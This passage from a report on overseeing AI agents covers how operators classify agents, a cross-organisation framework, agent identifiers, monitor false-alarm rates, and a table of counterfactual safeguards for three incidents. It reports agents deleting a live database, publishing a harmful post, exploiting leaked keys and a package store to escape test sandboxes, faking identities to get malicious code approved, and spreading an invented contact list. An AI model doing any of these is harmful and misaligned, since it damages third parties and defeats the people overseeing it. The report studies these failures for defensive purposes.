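| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes data, sends messages | Works in a sandbox or test environment |
| Access and design | Chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with set tools |

How much monitoring an agent gets depends on whether the operator classifies it by its task or by what it can reach. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment, which suggests light monitoring, but it could reach a key that deleted live data. OpenAI's agents also worked in a sandbox, where actions count as reversible only while the agents stay inside it. MJ Rathbun's blog post could count as low-stakes content or as a high-stakes message that might create legal liability. An operator would be safer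 classifying each agent by the worst action it could take if one safeguard failed.

Partnership on AI draws its evidence that detection reduces harm from safety-critical industries, and says researchers still need to work out how to design and evaluate detection for agents. OpenAI's tests on records of the Hugging Face incident are more direct evidence, but OpenAI already knew what its monitors should find. Monitors also need good records, and the Partnership found in a later report that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records companies need.

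### Agents that work across organisations

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, published their framework in August 2026 for the Australian government. It sorts measures by how much authority covers all the agents involved:

- One organisation controls every agent, so it can set permissions, keep complete logs and stop any of them.
- Several organisations share a platform and its rules. They can agree on joint tests and incident reports, but none can inspect or stop another's agents.
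- Agents meet on the open internet without shared rules. Each organisation can restrict only its own agents and should treat the others as untrustworthy.

An organisation can misjudge which situation it is in. The building firm controls its payment agent, but if a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails, the payment agent will be dealing with an agent the firm cannot inspect. MJ Rathbun was on the open internet, where matplotlib's maintainers could reject its code but had no authority over its operator. OpenAI controlled all its test agents, yet they reached companies that had not agreed to the tests.

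The framework covers failures that arise between agents and treats single-agent faults as background, so it is less useful for a case like PocketOS. It draws on published research and conversations with companies, and describes a selection of possible controls without prescribing any. Many of the controls for the open internet require shared services that do not yet exist.

Reid and colleagues apply some of the controls in hindsight to AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although people kept telling them the list did not exist. Reid and colleagues think recording who created each file, and on what evidence, would have helped. But the agents already ran on models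 from different companies, another measure the framework recommends, and the error still spread.

### Identifiers that lead back to an operator

An agent identifier is a label for one running agent that links it to an accountable person or organisation. Inside a company, it lets an investigator distinguish two copies of the same agent in the logs. On the internet, an agent can attach a signed identifier to its requests, and a website can check who issued it. Payment companies already do something similar. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder.

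An identifier would have given Shambaugh a way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator without waiting for the operator to come forward. It might also have made the operator more careful.

Agent identifiers could compromise the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent showed every website the same identifier, the sites could combine their records and learn what its operator reads, buys and asks about. A whistleblower or someone researching an illness has good reason to avoid that. The issuer could give the agent a different identifier for each site and reveal the operator's name only under a court order. This would protect operators from websites, but a careless issuer could still leak their names, and sites would find it harder to warn one another about a harmful agent.

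Evasion is a more serious problem, because the people most likely to misuse an agent are also the most likely to leave off its identifier. Anyone can run free software on their own computer, and no authority issues identifiers to all agents. Reid and colleagues compare agent identifiers with the security certificates that websites use. Those certificates became nearly universal after a service called Let's Encrypt issued them automatically and for free, but nobody yet does the same for agents.

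An agent can also pretend to be a person. TechTarget reports that the UK AI Security Institute found an Anthropic model creating fake online identities while trying to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. One person can also easily create many agent identities. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. A website could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to tell agents from people, and capable agents increasingly pass the usual tests.

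### How the measures apply to three incidents

The next table gives counterfactual judgements based on the public accounts of each incident. Nobody has rerun the incidents with these measures in place.

| Measure | PocketOS | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived keys (platform) | Would have prevented: a key limited to domains could not delete storage | No effect: the agent used access its operator had given it | Would have limited: leaked keys would have been less useful, but agents also exploited software flaws |
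| Reversible deletion (platform) | Would have limited: PocketOS could probably have recovered the same day | No effect: the harm came from a post | No effect: the agents copied data |
| Confirmation outside the model (agent maker) | Would have prevented, if someone read the request | Would have prevented, if the operator read the post and objected | Would have limited: OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged most dangerous actions, but not all |
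| Separate test and live systems (operator) | Would have prevented, if no live key was within reach | No effect: the isolated machine protected only the operator | Would have prevented, if no shared service offered a way out |
| Independent backup (operator) | Would have limited: only the latest changes would have been missing | No effect: nobody lost data | No effect: a backup cannot undo a theft |
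| Staged autonomy (operator) | Probably no effect: operators tend to give agents freedom in staging first | Would have prevented, if the operator was still reviewing posts | Would have limited: a small, closely watched run might have revealed the message board early |
| Named person who can stop a run (organisation) | No effect: there was no time | Would have limited: the agent would not have run for six more days, but the post was already public | Would have limited: a stop in June would have delayed the agents |
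| Real-time monitoring (agent maker or operator) | Would have prevented, if it blocked the command before it ran | Would have prevented, if it recognised the attack before publication | Would have prevented, if staff paused the tests when alerted |
| Agent identifier (operator, with an issuer) | No effect: Railway could already identify the account | Would have limited: Shambaugh could have contacted the operator | No effect: the agents used other people's keys |

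Only confirmation and monitoring would have made a difference in all three cases. Most of the other measures restrict what an agent can reach, but MJ Rathbun caused harm using access its operator meant it to have. Confirmation and monitoring can stop a harmful use of permitted access, but only if a person or program judges the action correctly.

### Slower work, false alarms and unread requests

Requiring approval for fewer actions leaves some mistakes unchecked. If the building firm's finance manager had to approve only payments above £5,000, she might get one request a week instead of fifty, and she would still review the £48,000 payment. But about one smaller payment every four weeks would go to the wrong company unless another check caught it.

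Reid and colleagues also suggest capping each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the organisation would slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A cap alone may not be enough, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, and discuss audits after the event, real-time monitoring and steering as separate kinds of oversight.

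Most of a monitor's alerts can be false because serious actions are rare. OpenAI found about 135 such actions per 100,000 replayed sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 120 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so nearly nine in ten would be false. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 187 hours.

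Cybersecurity teams already have this problem. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that many of their alerts are false. Srikumar also worked on the Partnership on AI's proposal.

Running the monitors costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that one set of Anthropic's classifiers originally added 23% to the computing cost of running a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by checking everything with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious cases to the expensive one. For example, if the cheap check adds 0.5% and passes on 2% of cases, the total is

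0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%

The second classifier, which uses more compute, checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch anything the first one misses. If the first catches 90% of harmful cases and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. These classifiers detect forbidden content in a model's output, so the compute saving may be different for a monitor that detects mistaken actions.

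Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and giving closer monitoring to an agent that checks loan applications than to one that summarises meetings. They point to network engineers, who may record only one in every 1,000 data packets. Sampling works for finding patterns in heavy traffic, but it would almost certainly have missed the single command that deleted PocketOS's database. An operator can sample routine actions but should check every deletion and payment.

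### Which measures can people adopt now?

A measure is worth its cost if the harm it prevents is larger. The share of the harm that it must prevent to break even is

break-even share = yearly cost / expected yearly harm

Suppose the building firm expects to lose £10,000 a year to wrong payments. A limit on its bank key that costs £200 a year to maintain is worthwhile if it prevents 2% of that loss. A monitoring service that costs £6,000 would have to prevent 60% of it to be worthwhile. The firm can reasonably adopt the limit without a trial, but it should ask for good evidence before buying the service.

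By this reasoning, most operators can already justify spending limits, an outside backup, a named person who can stop the agent, and keeping live keys off test machines. Platforms can usually justify delayed deletion and keys with narrow permissions. A large company with thousands of old keys may find it expensive to restrict them all, but it can start with those that can delete data or move money.

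Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring because, they argue, restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. They are partly right, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected agents to use a package store as a message board. But limiting a key's permissions requires less foresight than they suggest. PocketOS needed to know only that a key for managing web addresses did not require permission to delete anything, not why an agent might delete its database.

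Monitors, approval systems and rules for staged autonomy need trials because their value depends on how often they are right. A company could randomly assign jobs to different versions of a monitor, then compare the harm prevented, the false alarms, the hours of review and how often staff switched it off. If serious actions were as frequent as in OpenAI's replayed sessions, the company would need about 74,000 sessions to see 100 of them. Reid and colleagues suggest a quicker test, in which the company inserts known bad requests into the approval queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. However, the tests of failure attribution showed that planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

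Identifiers also need trials, preferably on several platforms at once, because if only one code repository required them, an operator like MJ Rathbun's could move to another.
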